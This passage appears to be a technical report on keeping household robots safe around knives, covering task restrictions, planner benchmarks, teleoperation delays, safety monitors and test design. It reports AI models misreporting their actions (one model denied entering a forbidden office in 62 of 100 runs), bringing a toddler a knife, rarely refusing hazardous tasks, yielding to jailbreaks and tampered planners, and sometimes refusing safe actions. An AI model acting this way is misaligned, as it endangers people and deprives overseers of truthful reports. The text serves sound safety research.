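| Pull the knife back towards the robot | Someone approaches from the front | The arm is slower than the person, and a fast pull can upset the robot's balance |
| Kneel or sit | The robot is losing its balance or must shut down | It takes time and clear floor, and brings a held blade down to a toddler's height |

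The order of the robot's actions matters as much as which actions it chooses. If a child runs in while the robot is slicing, the robot could first stop the cut and keep its balance, then lay the blade flat on the board if no hand is there, let go, and move its empty hand away. It should kneel only after that, and only if it still has a reason to. If a hand is under the blade, lifting the knife a few centimetres is better than lowering it. If the robot is carrying the knife across the room, it has no board to put it on, so it might turn the tip towards the floor, hold the knife close to its body and stand still.

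Every item in the table except the release needs a working computer and enough power for the movement, and a robot that is already toppling may have about a second to complete them all. A small reserve battery would cover a failure of the main one, but not a crashed balance controller or a broken knee joint. Protection against those faults has to work without power. It could be a wheeled or fixed base that can't topple, or a spring-loaded guard that closes over the blade when the current stops.

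## Deciding which tasks and tools to allow

Controlled stops and spring-loaded guards matter only once the robot is holding a knife. A *task restriction*, a rule that limits which tasks the robot does, which tools it uses, where it works or who may be nearby, can prevent it from picking up the knife at all. A good restriction removes whole rows from the hazard table for slicing a carrot, without anyone having to predict how the policy will move the robot. Every restriction also makes the robot less useful or less convenient for the household.

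### Four kinds of restriction

| What the rule limits | Example | Hazards it removes or reduces | What the household gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | An enclosed slicer replaces the chef's knife | Cutting, carrying, handing over, and most of the harm from a drop or fall | Carving meat, halving a squash, anything too big for the slicer |
| Task | The robot slices at the board but never fetches, hands over or washes the knife | Fetching, handing over, washing | Someone has to set the knife out and clean it |
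| Place | The knife stays at one fixed station | Carrying, and most of the storage risk | Cutting a cake at the table |
| People present | No blade while a child or pet is in the kitchen | The extra danger that a child or pet adds to every other row | Help at the busiest time of day |

Changing the tool reduces the risk most. An enclosed slicer keeps its blades inside a housing, and the robot presses the food down with a blunt pusher. A 40-newton push is hard to make safe with a bare blade, but with the pusher it is less than a third of ISO's force limit for a trapped hand. The main remaining hazard is cleaning, when someone takes the blades out. A knife with a rounded tip costs less and cuts more kinds of food, but it protects only against stabbing. Blunt-nosed scissors are a similar compromise for opening parcels.

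Task permissions should be narrow, because skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at a similar one. Permission to slice carrots, for example, shouldn't automatically extend to peeling them. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces Google DeepMind's July 2026 results, in which a humanoid using the same hand for both tasks succeeded in 92% of trials at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in.

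A rule about who may be present while the robot cuts inconveniences a family less than it first seems to, since the robot can slice the carrots at ten in the morning and put them in the fridge. The rule is a much greater burden on a frail person who lives alone, because she is always at home and may want the robot because she can't cut food herself. Staying out of the kitchen while the robot cuts may be tolerable for her, but an enclosed slicer is better.

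Applying all four rules at once would remove nearly all of the risk, but it would also limit the robot to pressing a pusher. A household could reasonably buy a food processor instead, since it is much cheaper.

### What makers permit

Two news reports on NEO's launch in late October 2025 describe the robot's uses but don't mention a ban on hot, heavy or sharp objects. Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, lists folding laundry, organising shelves, tidying and fetching items, and gives a carrying capacity of about 25 kilograms. Jungco (2025), in *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Promises Help With Household Chores*, adds that NEO can't cook yet. These reports don't show that 1X permits knives, but they also give buyers no rule to rely on. In February 2026, Merritt listed unloading the dishwasher, which usually involves handling knives, among NEO's chores.

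Owners can book remote operators for harder chores, and it is also unclear whether any rule about knives would apply to these operators. Jungco quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting "controls over when and what the operator can do", so some limits apply. A buyer should ask 1X about this separately, because if a ban covered only the autonomous policy, the knife jobs would go to the operator, who would move the same blade with the same arm.

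Figure's accounts of its 2026 home trials and dishwasher run list chores that the robots completed, but they don't show what the company would forbid in a product.

Other makers set limits on places and people more often than on tools:

- In May 2020 Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) stated that its four-legged robot was not intended for use in homes or near children. The company repeated the bar on home use in December 2023, in Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023).
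- The humanoid maker EngineAI warns of impacts and falls in an undated notice, EngineAI's *Product Safe Use Statement and Disclaimer*. It recommends that pregnant women and elderly people not operate its robots alone, and it makes guardians liable if a child uses one without permission and causes harm.
- An undated page for a wheeled home robot with a tray, temi's *Safety Warning*, rules out hot drinks on the tray, requires constant adult supervision of children under 13, and tells owners not to leave pets unattended around the robot.

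These are mostly warnings, which come last in the ISO 12100 order.

Google DeepMind sells the model that plans the task, not the robot itself, and its limit is the broadest. In its July model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, including areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably lead to injury. Slicing a carrot beside a child fits that description. A developer who relied on the model to keep a knife away from people would go against the company's terms.

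### Where to enforce a restriction

Rules are easiest to set in the owner's app. NEO's maker, for example, promises "no go" zones, which an owner could use to keep the robot out of the kitchen. But that wouldn't keep it away from a fruit knife left on the coffee table. Similarly, a timetable that allows cutting only in the morning, when a young child is usually at nursery, doesn't protect the child on a day the nursery is closed.

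Many robots use a large language model to turn a request into steps, which a separate policy then carries out. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the example of a request to cut an apple, which the planner expands into finding the apple, putting it on the board, finding a knife, grabbing it and cutting. A filter that looks for the word "knife" in the owner's request would miss "slice this apple" or "get this parcel open". A check on the finished plan would catch both, but only if the plan mentions the knife. If the plan just has the step "open parcel", the policy may pick up whatever blade its training demonstrations used.

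The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes several systems that check plans and movements in this way. Safety Chip tests each proposed action against rules about the order of events, blocks violations and prompts the planner to try again. An owner could use it for a rule such as "never pick up the knife until the kitchen door is closed". RoboSafe generates its own checks from the robot's recent actions. CORE checks movements by marking safety regions in the camera image and filtering the controller's commands to comply with them.

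Object recognition can stop a robot from gripping a blade, whatever it was asked to do, but only if the robot detects the blade. A robot clearing the counter may not detect a knife under a tea towel, and may squeeze both together. It can also miss a blade in plain view. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, April 2026) reports that an earlier Gemini robotics model, asked to point to the tools in a picture, missed the scissors, while the newer model found them. Recognition can also be too strict, so that the robot refuses to put away a butter knife.

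Physical restrictions are the hardest to bypass with instructions. A lock on the knife drawer works whatever the planner decides, and a dock can release one approved tool that fits only the robot's wrist. The shape of the hand offers little protection, though, because fingers that can hold a wooden spoon can hold a knife. A lock also can't control how the robot uses a tool it is allowed to have. Suppose the robot uses a screwdriver to lever open a tin of paint. If the shaft pivots one centimetre from its tip and the robot pushes 20 centimetres from the pivot, a 40-newton push becomes 800 newtons at the tip. The force cap doesn't prevent this, because the hand never exceeds 40 newtons. When the lid gives way, the screwdriver can jump towards anyone standing close by.

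Remote operators are another reason to put the most important rules in the low-level controller. An operator who moves the arm directly bypasses the planner and any rule that exists only there. If the controller prevents the fingers from closing on a recognised blade, that limit applies to both the operator and the policy.

### Whether planning models recognise danger

Developers can now write safety rules for a robot in ordinary language because language models can read it. In 2009, roboticists dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because "they are in English", according to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (March 2025). The paper proposed written "constitutions" for robots and a benchmark, ASIMOV, to test them. Automatic amendments to one machine-written constitution raised its alignment rate on the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%, which still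 leaves a wrong answer in about one case in five.

Google DeepMind has expanded the benchmark several times. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced ASIMOV-2.0 in September 2025, with three parts:

- **Injury** has 319 written scenarios based on American hospital reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge how severe it is, and predict whether a proposed action would make things better or worse.
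- **Video** has 287 generated clips in which a safe situation turns dangerous. The model has to identify the risk and the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.
- **Constraints** has 164 pairs of an image and a rule, such as a limit on the weight that the robot may lift. The model points to objects that it may handle, and any point on a forbidden object counts as a violation.

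Five people rated each injury scenario and each video, and the researchers discarded cases with too much disagreement. The best models of the time correctly named the injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. They did worse at judging actions, where the top score was 74%, and worse still with images. Every model broke the constraints in at least 38.6% of cases, and the worst did so in 75%. On video, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last safe moment within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time, more than the 97 centimetres of clearance calculated earlier for a knife.

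Newer models score far higher. Utomo gives DeepMind's figures from July 2026 for following safety instructions and for a test of human proximity at one metre:

| Model | Safety instructions | Human proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Graesser and Xu presented ER 1.6 in April as Google's safest robotics model yet. Three months later, it came last by a wide margin in the company's own comparison (first row), so such labels can be misleading.

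ER 2's scores are good, but they don't justify using it as the safety device for a knife. If a planner faced 20 decisions a day as hard as those in the test, a 2.1% error rate would mean about three broken rules a week. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. However, its streaming service accepts only one image per second, according to Utomo. A child can walk 1.6 metres between two images. ER 2 could reasonably decide whether the robot should start cutting while someone is in the room, but stopping the blade requires a faster system.

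Two additions in 2026 moved the benchmark closer to what a planner does on a robot. Parada (2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic on 30 July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It measures whether a planner refuses unsafe commands to the movement policy, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The announcement gives no scores for it. The latest addition, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, followed on 10 November and tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Google reported 99.5% resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). At that rate, one attempt in 200 still succeeds. The score also doesn't cover unsafe requests that aren't jailbreaks, such as a toddler asking for the knife.

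Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested almost exactly that case. They put the five latest generally available Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version. When they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so 30% is not an estimate of what would happen in homes, but the result is still strong evidence against approving a planner on written tests alone. Rules about where a robot may go also need independent checks, because Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs when it knew or suspected that it had. An owner therefore needs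 the robot's position log to check that it stayed out of the kitchen.

AI models also rarely refused hazardous tasks when they controlled physical robots. In September 2026 the group Robocurve gave three models control of real two-armed robots and ordered five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. Refusal rates were about as low in older simulations. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that in *SafeAgentBench*, which gave household planners hazardous tasks in 2024, the most cautious planner using GPT-4 rejected 10% of the detailed ones. Recognising a hazard doesn't reliably lead to a refusal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in another benchmark, AgentSafe, even models with strong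 perception refused almost nothing.

Testing whether a robot refuses dangerous requests also misses many kitchen dangers, because the request itself is harmless. A robot told to clear the table may lift a napkin and find a steak knife. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that systems which block bad instructions struggle with risks that appear partway through a task, when the robot has to deal with the hazard and carry on. In IS-Bench, a benchmark of 161 such household scenarios, prompting models to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish the task.

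Researchers have also shown that a tampered planning model can redirect a cutting task to a dummy hand. A planner can therefore help enforce a restriction, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models as robot planners in sessions of 100 turns and found behaviour ranging from refusing safe actions to outright violations. It suggests that the language model handle judgements that depend on context, while simpler fixed monitors enforce the hard limits.

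### The case for and against a blanket ban

The simplest hard limit is to ban the robot from picking up blades. A tester can check this by placing knives in drawers, sinks and piles of washing-up and recording each time the robot grasps one. Allowing the robot to slice carrots requires much more: a force cap, a safe distance, a way to put the knife down, and injury data for sharpened blades, which nobody has yet collected. A ban also sacrifices little usefulness for now, because home robots can barely cook.

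A ban on knives will rule out more useful work as household robots improve. Preparing food is one of the chores that people with weak hands most need help with, and a robot that can't cut anything can't make most meals. An enclosed slicer lets the robot do some of the cutting without lifting the ban.

The more serious objection is that a robot banned from using knives will still come across them. If its developers leave blades out of the training data because the robot will never use one, the policy has no example of what to do with a paring knife in the cutlery basket, and the robot may grip it like a spoon. Operators can keep the ban and still train the robot to respond to knives by recording demonstrations with blunt replicas, in which the robot recognises the blade, stops, leaves it where it is and calls an adult. Testers then have to measure whether the robot avoids picking up a knife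 by mistake.

A strict ban on handling knives would apply even when a knife is lying on the floor, a toddler is walking towards it, and the robot is nearer than the parent. The robot would leave the knife there and raise the alarm. An exception would let it move the knife out of reach, but it could then drop the knife or fall while carrying it in a hurry, with a child close by. On present evidence, raising the alarm is the better rule. It depends on an adult being near enough to respond, so the household also needs a rule that the robot is never the only one watching the child.

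## Supervising the robot at work

Supervising a robot while it cuts helps only if the supervisor notices the danger and stops the blade in time. An alarm about a knife on the floor has the same weakness, because an adult has to get there before the toddler does. Supervision can take four forms, and each leaves different dangers uncovered.

| Form of supervision | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
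|---|---|---|
| A remote operator drives the robot | Bad decisions, such as handing a knife to a toddler | Harm that happens outside the cameras' view or faster than the operator can respond |
| A remote operator watches the policy and can take over | Slow mistakes that show up on video | Sudden movements, and anything the operator fails to notice |
| A person in the room holds a stop button | Dangers that they can see coming, even behind the robot | A hand that reaches the blade before they press the button |
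| An automatic monitor halts the robot or calls for help | Fast dangers, if it detects them quickly enough | Dangers that it doesn't recognise |

A remote operator may make the robot press too hard without feeling it. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), from a team at the robot maker AgiBot, reports that force control reduced peak contact forces by 55–71% compared with position control in teleoperated tasks. The robot's force and speed limits should therefore remain active no matter who is driving.

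A person in the room can see what the cameras miss and can move a child away from the robot. But the stop button has to be within reach, because walking to one on a wall two metres away takes more than a second. For a robot that balances on two legs, the button also has to trigger a controlled stop instead of cutting the power.

### How far the blade moves before a person can stop it

Suppose a remote operator is watching the robot carry a knife at 0.5 metres per second when a child comes round the corner. The video takes 0.1 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 0.5 seconds to recognise the danger and press stop. The command takes another 0.1 seconds to get back. In those 0.7 seconds the blade moves

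0.5 m/s × 0.7 s = 0.35 m.

The robot moves another 7.5 centimetres if braking takes 0.3 seconds. A child walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.1 metres during a 0.7-second delay before braking starts. Increasing the delay from 0.15 to 0.7 seconds raises the clearance calculated earlier for a knife from 97 centimetres to about 2.1 metres, which is more than most kitchens have room for.

Good equipment can keep delays at or below those assumed for the video and the command. *Teleopit* (2026) measured 0.05 to 0.15 seconds from an operator's movement to the first visible response, using Wi-Fi. *ExtremControl* (2026) reports 0.054 seconds for its own humanoid system but notes that existing systems often add about 0.2 seconds. The AgiBot team found that filters used to smooth the operator's movements can make the robot lag by over 0.2 seconds, even when they take less than a millisecond to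 compute. The team recommends a total delay below about 0.1 seconds.

Delays vary much more over longer networks. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) tested a surgical robot over several emulated networks and one real remote connection. On the slowest emulated network, the median delay was 0.52 seconds for video and 0.39 seconds for commands. A knife would move 46 centimetres during these two delays, even if the operator reacted instantly. The real connection had a total delay of less than 0.03 seconds, so remote control doesn't always involve long delays. The maker has to measure the delay on the customer's own network, including at busy times.

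The operator's half-second reaction time is an assumption. *ExtremControl* gives a typical human reaction time of about 0.2 seconds, which would reduce the blade's travel to 20 centimetres. Someone waiting for a known signal could plausibly react that fast, but judging whether a child is about to reach for the board probably takes longer.

Delay also makes an operator worse at controlling the robot. In *ExtremControl*, with ten trials per task, added delay cut the share of ping-pong balls that the operator returned from 80% to 20%, but only slowed cube stacking, from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. An operator with a poor connection might therefore slice a carrot well in an empty kitchen,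 which is more like stacking cubes, but react too late to pull the knife away from a child, which is more like returning a ping-pong ball.

A person can therefore interrupt dangers that take several seconds to develop and are easy to see. In the carrot example, these include the robot taking the wrong knife, setting off across the room with it, and leaving it at the edge of the counter. A person can't reliably interrupt a hand reaching onto the board, a handle slipping in the robot's grip, or a fall. A hand moving at walking speed covers 45 centimetres in less than 0.3 seconds. A toppling robot hits the floor in about 1.2 seconds, so the operator's command would arrive with only half a second left. These hazards need automatic or physical protection, such as a safety filter, a guard over the board, or a base that can't topple.

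Slowing the knife down enough to solve this would be impractical. To keep it from moving 2 centimetres in 0.7 seconds, the robot would have to carry it at less than 3 centimetres per second, and at that speed a three-metre trip would take more than a minute and a half.

### Taking control from the policy

An operator who is only watching also has to take control before doing anything more complicated than pressing stop. In 20 trials on an industrial robot, *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) found that the operator needed 3 to 10 seconds after stopping the robot to gain effective manual control. If a household robot kept moving a knife at 0.5 metres per second for that long, the blade would travel 1.5 to 5 metres. The operator should therefore stop the robot before taking over. Even then, the blade may stay exposed for up to ten seconds unless the robot can make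 it safe on its own.

The handover can also cause a sudden movement. Some systems use absolute mapping, in which each position of the operator's hand corresponds to one position of the robot's hand. If the operator's arm is lower than the robot's when control passes, the robot may swing the knife down to match. If the operator's fingers are open, the robot may drop the knife. Relative mapping, which copies only the operator's movements after takeover, avoids the jump in position. For a knife, the controller should also keep the grip closed until the operator deliberately releases it.

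*Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) developed a method to make handovers smoother for robot hands with fingers. It also tested how well operators worked once they had control. On a task of picking up and placing parts, the method led to 87.5% fewer grasp failures than ordinary teleoperation and took 19.1% less time. A failed grasp could make a knife fall off the counter, which matters much more than dropping a plastic part.

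Operators also have to decide when to step in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports the reasons people gave for intervening while supervising a mobile robot exploring an area. Novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping or failing to make progress. One participant of intermediate skill waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. Waiting is sensible with a stuck robot, but a robot moving a knife smoothly towards a child looks as if it is working normally. Operators would need training on recordings of near misses with knives, as well as on robots that have stopped.

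### Attention during long, uneventful watching

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. In an experiment from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a clock-like dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. Their detection rate fell by roughly ten percentage points after the first half-hour and didn't recover.

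Dangerous movements by a good robot are even rarer than the signals Mackworth's volunteers watched for, which came every few minutes on average. If a robot makes a dangerous movement on one carrying trip in 10,000, the invented rate used earlier, an operator who watches 240 trips per shift will see one about every 42 shifts. With a better policy, the operator waits even longer between dangerous movements and may be least alert when one happens.

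The equipment also limits how long an operator can work. AgiBot's operators felt discomfort after about 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset and after about 62 minutes at a screen. These figures measure comfort rather than attention, but they are a good reason to keep sessions short. It is reasonable to ask a person to supervise ten minutes of vegetable cutting, but not to watch all day for a rare mistake unless software tells them when to look.

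### 1X's remote experts

Expert Mode brings remote supervision into ordinary homes by letting NEO owners book a remote operator for harder chores. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and sees through the robot's cameras. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the operator also hears through the robot's microphones. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) write in *NEO Home Robot* that the operator's guidance also helps the robot learn.

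The owner sets the times and tasks for Expert Mode, and The Jerusalem Post reports that an expert can't take over without the owner's approval. This protects privacy, but it also means that 1X staff may not be watching when NEO works on its own. Expert Mode is mainly for getting difficult chores done and collecting training data, so a family shouldn't count on an expert to stop the robot at other times.

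Privacy settings can also hide the people who most need protection. 1X lets owners blur people in the operator's view, which may leave the operator unable to tell where a child's fingers are. If 1X ever allows its robot to use knives, it should either turn blurring off while the robot holds one, with the owner's consent, or show the operator a plain outline of each hand.

Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, says that for now NEO can't pick up anything sharp, hot or too heavy, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This is a clearer rule than the launch reports gave. The article mentions it while describing the remote operators, but doesn't specify whether software prevents NEO from gripping a blade or 1X tells its operators not to try.

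Børnich has acknowledged that remote operators may do much of the work at first, The Jerusalem Post reports. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO in October as controlled by an operator in a headset. 1X, however, says that NEO works autonomously by default. Its product page, *NEO*, adds that owners can pilot the robot "from anywhere in the world" with the app and a headset. An owner driving it over hotel Wi-Fi might have a much longer delay and less practice than a trained expert.

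The same page lists a hand speed of 8 metres per second, presumably the hardware's maximum. At that speed the hand would move 5.6 metres in 0.7 seconds, so it would finish any movement within its reach before an operator could respond. The robot therefore needs a speed limit even when an expert is supervising it.

1X's launch statement and published specifications don't give the delay between expert and robot, how many robots one expert supervises, or what NEO does if the connection fails during a chore. It is easy to design a robot to stop when its connection fails. For example, if the robot normally receives a message every 50 milliseconds and starts a controlled stop after missing three, a knife moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 7.5 centimetres before it begins to brake. A buyer should ask 1X for its actual figures.

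### Monitors that watch the scene

Software can monitor a robot without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) tests how well vision-language models recognise dangerous robot behaviour on video. It has 438 simulated or AI-generated clips set in six parts of the home: bedroom, bathroom, living room, dining room, study and balcony. None are set in the kitchen, although cutting and piercing is one of the benchmark's four danger categories.

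People marked when each danger first became visible, when the harm could no longer be prevented, and when it occurred. An alarm counts as optimal if it comes after the danger becomes visible and at least 0.2 seconds before the harm can no longer be prevented.

Pu and colleagues also built a two-stage monitor called HD-Guard. A small, fast model labels each image green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot immediately. A yellow label sends recent images to a larger model, which reasons about what might happen next, while the fast model keeps checking new images. The system normally checks one image per second, and five per second once it detects a possible danger.

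HD-Guard gave an optimal alarm in only 15% of the clips. In 25%, it raised the alarm too early, before any danger was visible. Another 32% counted as missed under the benchmark's rules, although in most of these the monitor did report a danger, apparently only after the harm had happened. In the remaining clips, the alarm came after the deadline for an optimal alarm but before the harm.

HD-Guard's average processing delay was 3.1 seconds, long enough for a knife moving at 0.5 metres per second to travel about 1.5 metres. Pu and colleagues argue that the system's tendency to raise the alarm early, by 2.4 seconds on average, compensates for much of this delay. The alarm would still be 0.7 seconds late on average, and an early alarm in one clip doesn't make up for a late one in another. HD-Guard might detect that the robot has left a knife on the sofa, but it is far too slow to protect a hand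 on the chopping board.

More capable models can help with mistakes that unfold slowly. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra supervise a robot policy in simulated kitchens, where by default it checked the robot after every eight seconds of motion. The supervisor raised task success from 57.5% to 70.5% over 200 scenes. In one scene, the robot was supposed to put a cucumber-peeling tool on the chopping board. When it stalled, the supervisor told it to fetch the green-handled peeler, but the robot delivered a knife. The supervisor then took control of the gripper and moved it to the peeler, and the policy finished the task.

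That is a good result for a cooking robot, but the robot had already picked up and moved a knife that nobody had asked for. In a separate check of 35 failed attempts at a skill, 22 still failed after the supervisor intervened, so spotting a mistake doesn't always let the robot correct it. When the robot is holding a knife, an alarm should trigger a movement that engineers have already tested, such as laying the blade flat, rather than a new instruction to the policy that has just gone wrong.

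### Monitors that read the policy's internal signals

A faster kind of monitor uses internal numbers that the policy has already computed. *SAFE* (2025) found that these numbers tend to differ between a VLA's failing and successful runs, even across different tasks. Its developers trained a small network on both kinds of run to turn the numbers into a failure score. An alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold. The calculation adds less than a millisecond.

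On simulated tasks that the detector had not seen in training, the better version had a ROC-AUC of 78 out of 100, compared with 50 for guessing. Given one failed run and one successful run, it would give the failed run the higher failure score about 78% of the time. The share of failures it misses depends on the threshold the user sets.

SAFE sets its alarm threshold using successful runs. If the accepted false-alarm rate is 5% of such runs, the method guarantees that rate on average, provided that new runs resemble the old ones. Runs in a new kitchen may not. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, but a parent would want one that covers missed dangers.

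SAFE has a more basic limitation as protection for people, because it detects only failure at the task. If a child reaches for a slice while the robot is cutting the carrot correctly, the failure score may stay low because the task is going well. The alarm can also come late. In one test on a real arm, it came after the object had slipped out of the gripper, which would be too late if the object were a knife.

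*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a similar monitor, SimpleVLA-Guard, trained to detect unsafe behaviour instead of failure. The researchers released it in April 2026, along with the deliberately hazardous scenes that supplied its training data. The monitor tracks how the internal signals of a policy called π0 change over time. It caught 73% of unsafe runs on familiar tasks and 69% on new ones, with false alarms in no more than 10% of safe runs.

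When Zhang and colleagues let the monitor stop the robot, the unsafe-event rate in their hazardous scenes fell from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. Success at ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points when the tasks were familiar and 10 when they were new. This is a large safety gain for a small loss in task success, but nearly half of the new-task runs in the hazardous scenes were still unsafe. The hazards involved damage and the misuse of dangerous objects, including grasping a knife, but not contact with a person. SimpleVLA-Guard may therefore help enforce a ban on picking up knives, but there is no evidence yet that it would protect a child's hand.

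### False alarms and missed dangers

The published figures measure different things, so the table can't rank the monitors. None of them comes close to what a knife needs.

| Monitor | Missed | False or early alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-Guard | 32% of dangers | Too early in 25% of hazardous clips | 3.1 s on average |
| SimpleVLA-Guard, new tasks | 31% of unsafe runs | At most 10% of safe runs | None given with these results |
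| SAFE, new tasks | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Under 1 ms to compute, but some alarms come after the failure |

Even a false-alarm rate of 10% would be hard to live with. Suppose a robot does 20 tasks a day, and one task in 1,000 becomes dangerous. With SimpleVLA-Guard's figures for new tasks, the monitor would interrupt the robot needlessly about twice a day and catch a real danger about once every ten weeks, or roughly 145 false alarms for each real one. A family would probably stop checking what had caused the alarms, and some families would switch the monitor off.

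A less sensitive monitor is easier to tolerate but more often leaves the blade moving when it should stop. The results in HomeSafe-Bench show how large this trade-off can be. Claude Opus 4.1, now more than a year old, missed only 10% of the dangers but raised the alarm too early in 67% of the clips. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, raised it too early in only 11% of the clips but missed 55% of the dangers. Newer models may do better on both measures.

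The best threshold depends partly on whether owners leave the monitor on. If a sensitive monitor catches 90% of dangers but half of owners switch it off, it stops only 45% of dangers across all homes. A less sensitive monitor that catches 69% would stop more if every owner left it on.

Designers can also make false alarms less annoying. At a low score, the robot could lift the blade and pause for two seconds, then continue if a second check finds nothing wrong. Only a high score would end the task and call someone. Frequent pauses are tolerable when the robot is slicing carrots for the fridge, although pausing has to be safe for anyone nearby. The maker can also let the robot use knives only while the monitor is on. If the owner switches it off, the robot can still fold laundry but can't pick up a blade.

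## Testing for unsafe behaviour as well as success

A monitor, a filter or a stop button is useful only if it works when a hand is near the blade, and having a robot slice carrots in an empty kitchen doesn't test that. If the arm swings the knife past the edge of the counter, where a child's fingers could be, on its way to the board, a tester who checks only whether the carrots were sliced still records a success.

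Hidden faults of this kind are common in simulation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran 24 policies on standard simulated tasks and checked whether each run broke safety limits, for example by pressing on furniture with more than 200 newtons or shifting a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres. Fifteen policies succeeded in over 90% of tabletop trials, but each broke a limit in 18–28% of those trials. On kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke a limit, depending on the policy. These are not injury rates, because the scenes contained no people. The 200-newton limit is also far above the force needed to push a knife through skin.

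A tester could check knife movements in a similar way, by recording the blade's path in ordinary trials and comparing it with a digital model of a hand at the edge of the board. This takes little effort and would reveal the swing over the counter. It can't show whether the robot would have stopped for a hand it could see, so the tester also needs trials with a hazard present.

### Setting up the trials

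The tester first defines the unsafe events, with numerical limits such as the 30 centimetres between blade and child in the earlier example. Fan and colleagues took their limits from standards, hardware ratings and earlier benchmarks rather than from the policies' results. This prevents testers from choosing limits that their robot will just meet.

The robot must also be able to complete the task without causing the event. In one of Fan's kitchen tasks, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit. That may mean the limit was unreasonable for that task. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *SafeStage* by keeping only tasks they had confirmed could end both safely and successfully.

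The tester next runs control trials without the hazard to confirm that the robot can do the job. The tester then adds one hazard, such as a dummy hand beside the board, and repeats the task with the same instruction to the robot, varying the hand's position and speed, the lighting and the carrot. For each trial, the tester records success and unsafe events separately, as in this table of invented numbers.

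| 200 trials with a dummy hand | No unsafe event | Unsafe event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot sliced | 150 | 26 | 176 |
| Carrot not sliced | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| **Total** | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The robot sliced the carrot in 176 of 200 trials (88%), but an unsafe event occurred in 32 trials (16%). It sliced the carrot safely in 150 trials (75%). A developer who investigated only the 24 failures would find six of the unsafe events and miss the 26 that occurred in successful trials.

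The unsafe-event rate can also mislead on its own, because a robot that hardly moves rarely causes harm. Of the four policies that Luo and colleagues tested, GR00T N1.7 left the fewest unsafe scenes at the end of a task, but it completed only 11% of its runs. It may have failed before it could put anything down in a dangerous place.

Luo and colleagues built 97 simulated tasks in which the obvious way to finish is unsafe. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can to a plate, but the can is holding up a bottle. Moving the can straight to the plate counts as a success, even though the bottle falls. Across the four policies tested, the robot completed 34% of runs but only 10% safely, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. A general reminder to work safely changed almost nothing. Describing the specific danger reduced safe successes to 6% of runs, mainly because the robot completed fewer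 tasks. Telling a household robot to be careful with a knife therefore may not help.

The simulation also ran for five seconds after each success, in case something slid or fell. If the robot leaves a knife out on the counter, the tester should watch for much longer.

### RedVLA's search for dangerous scenes

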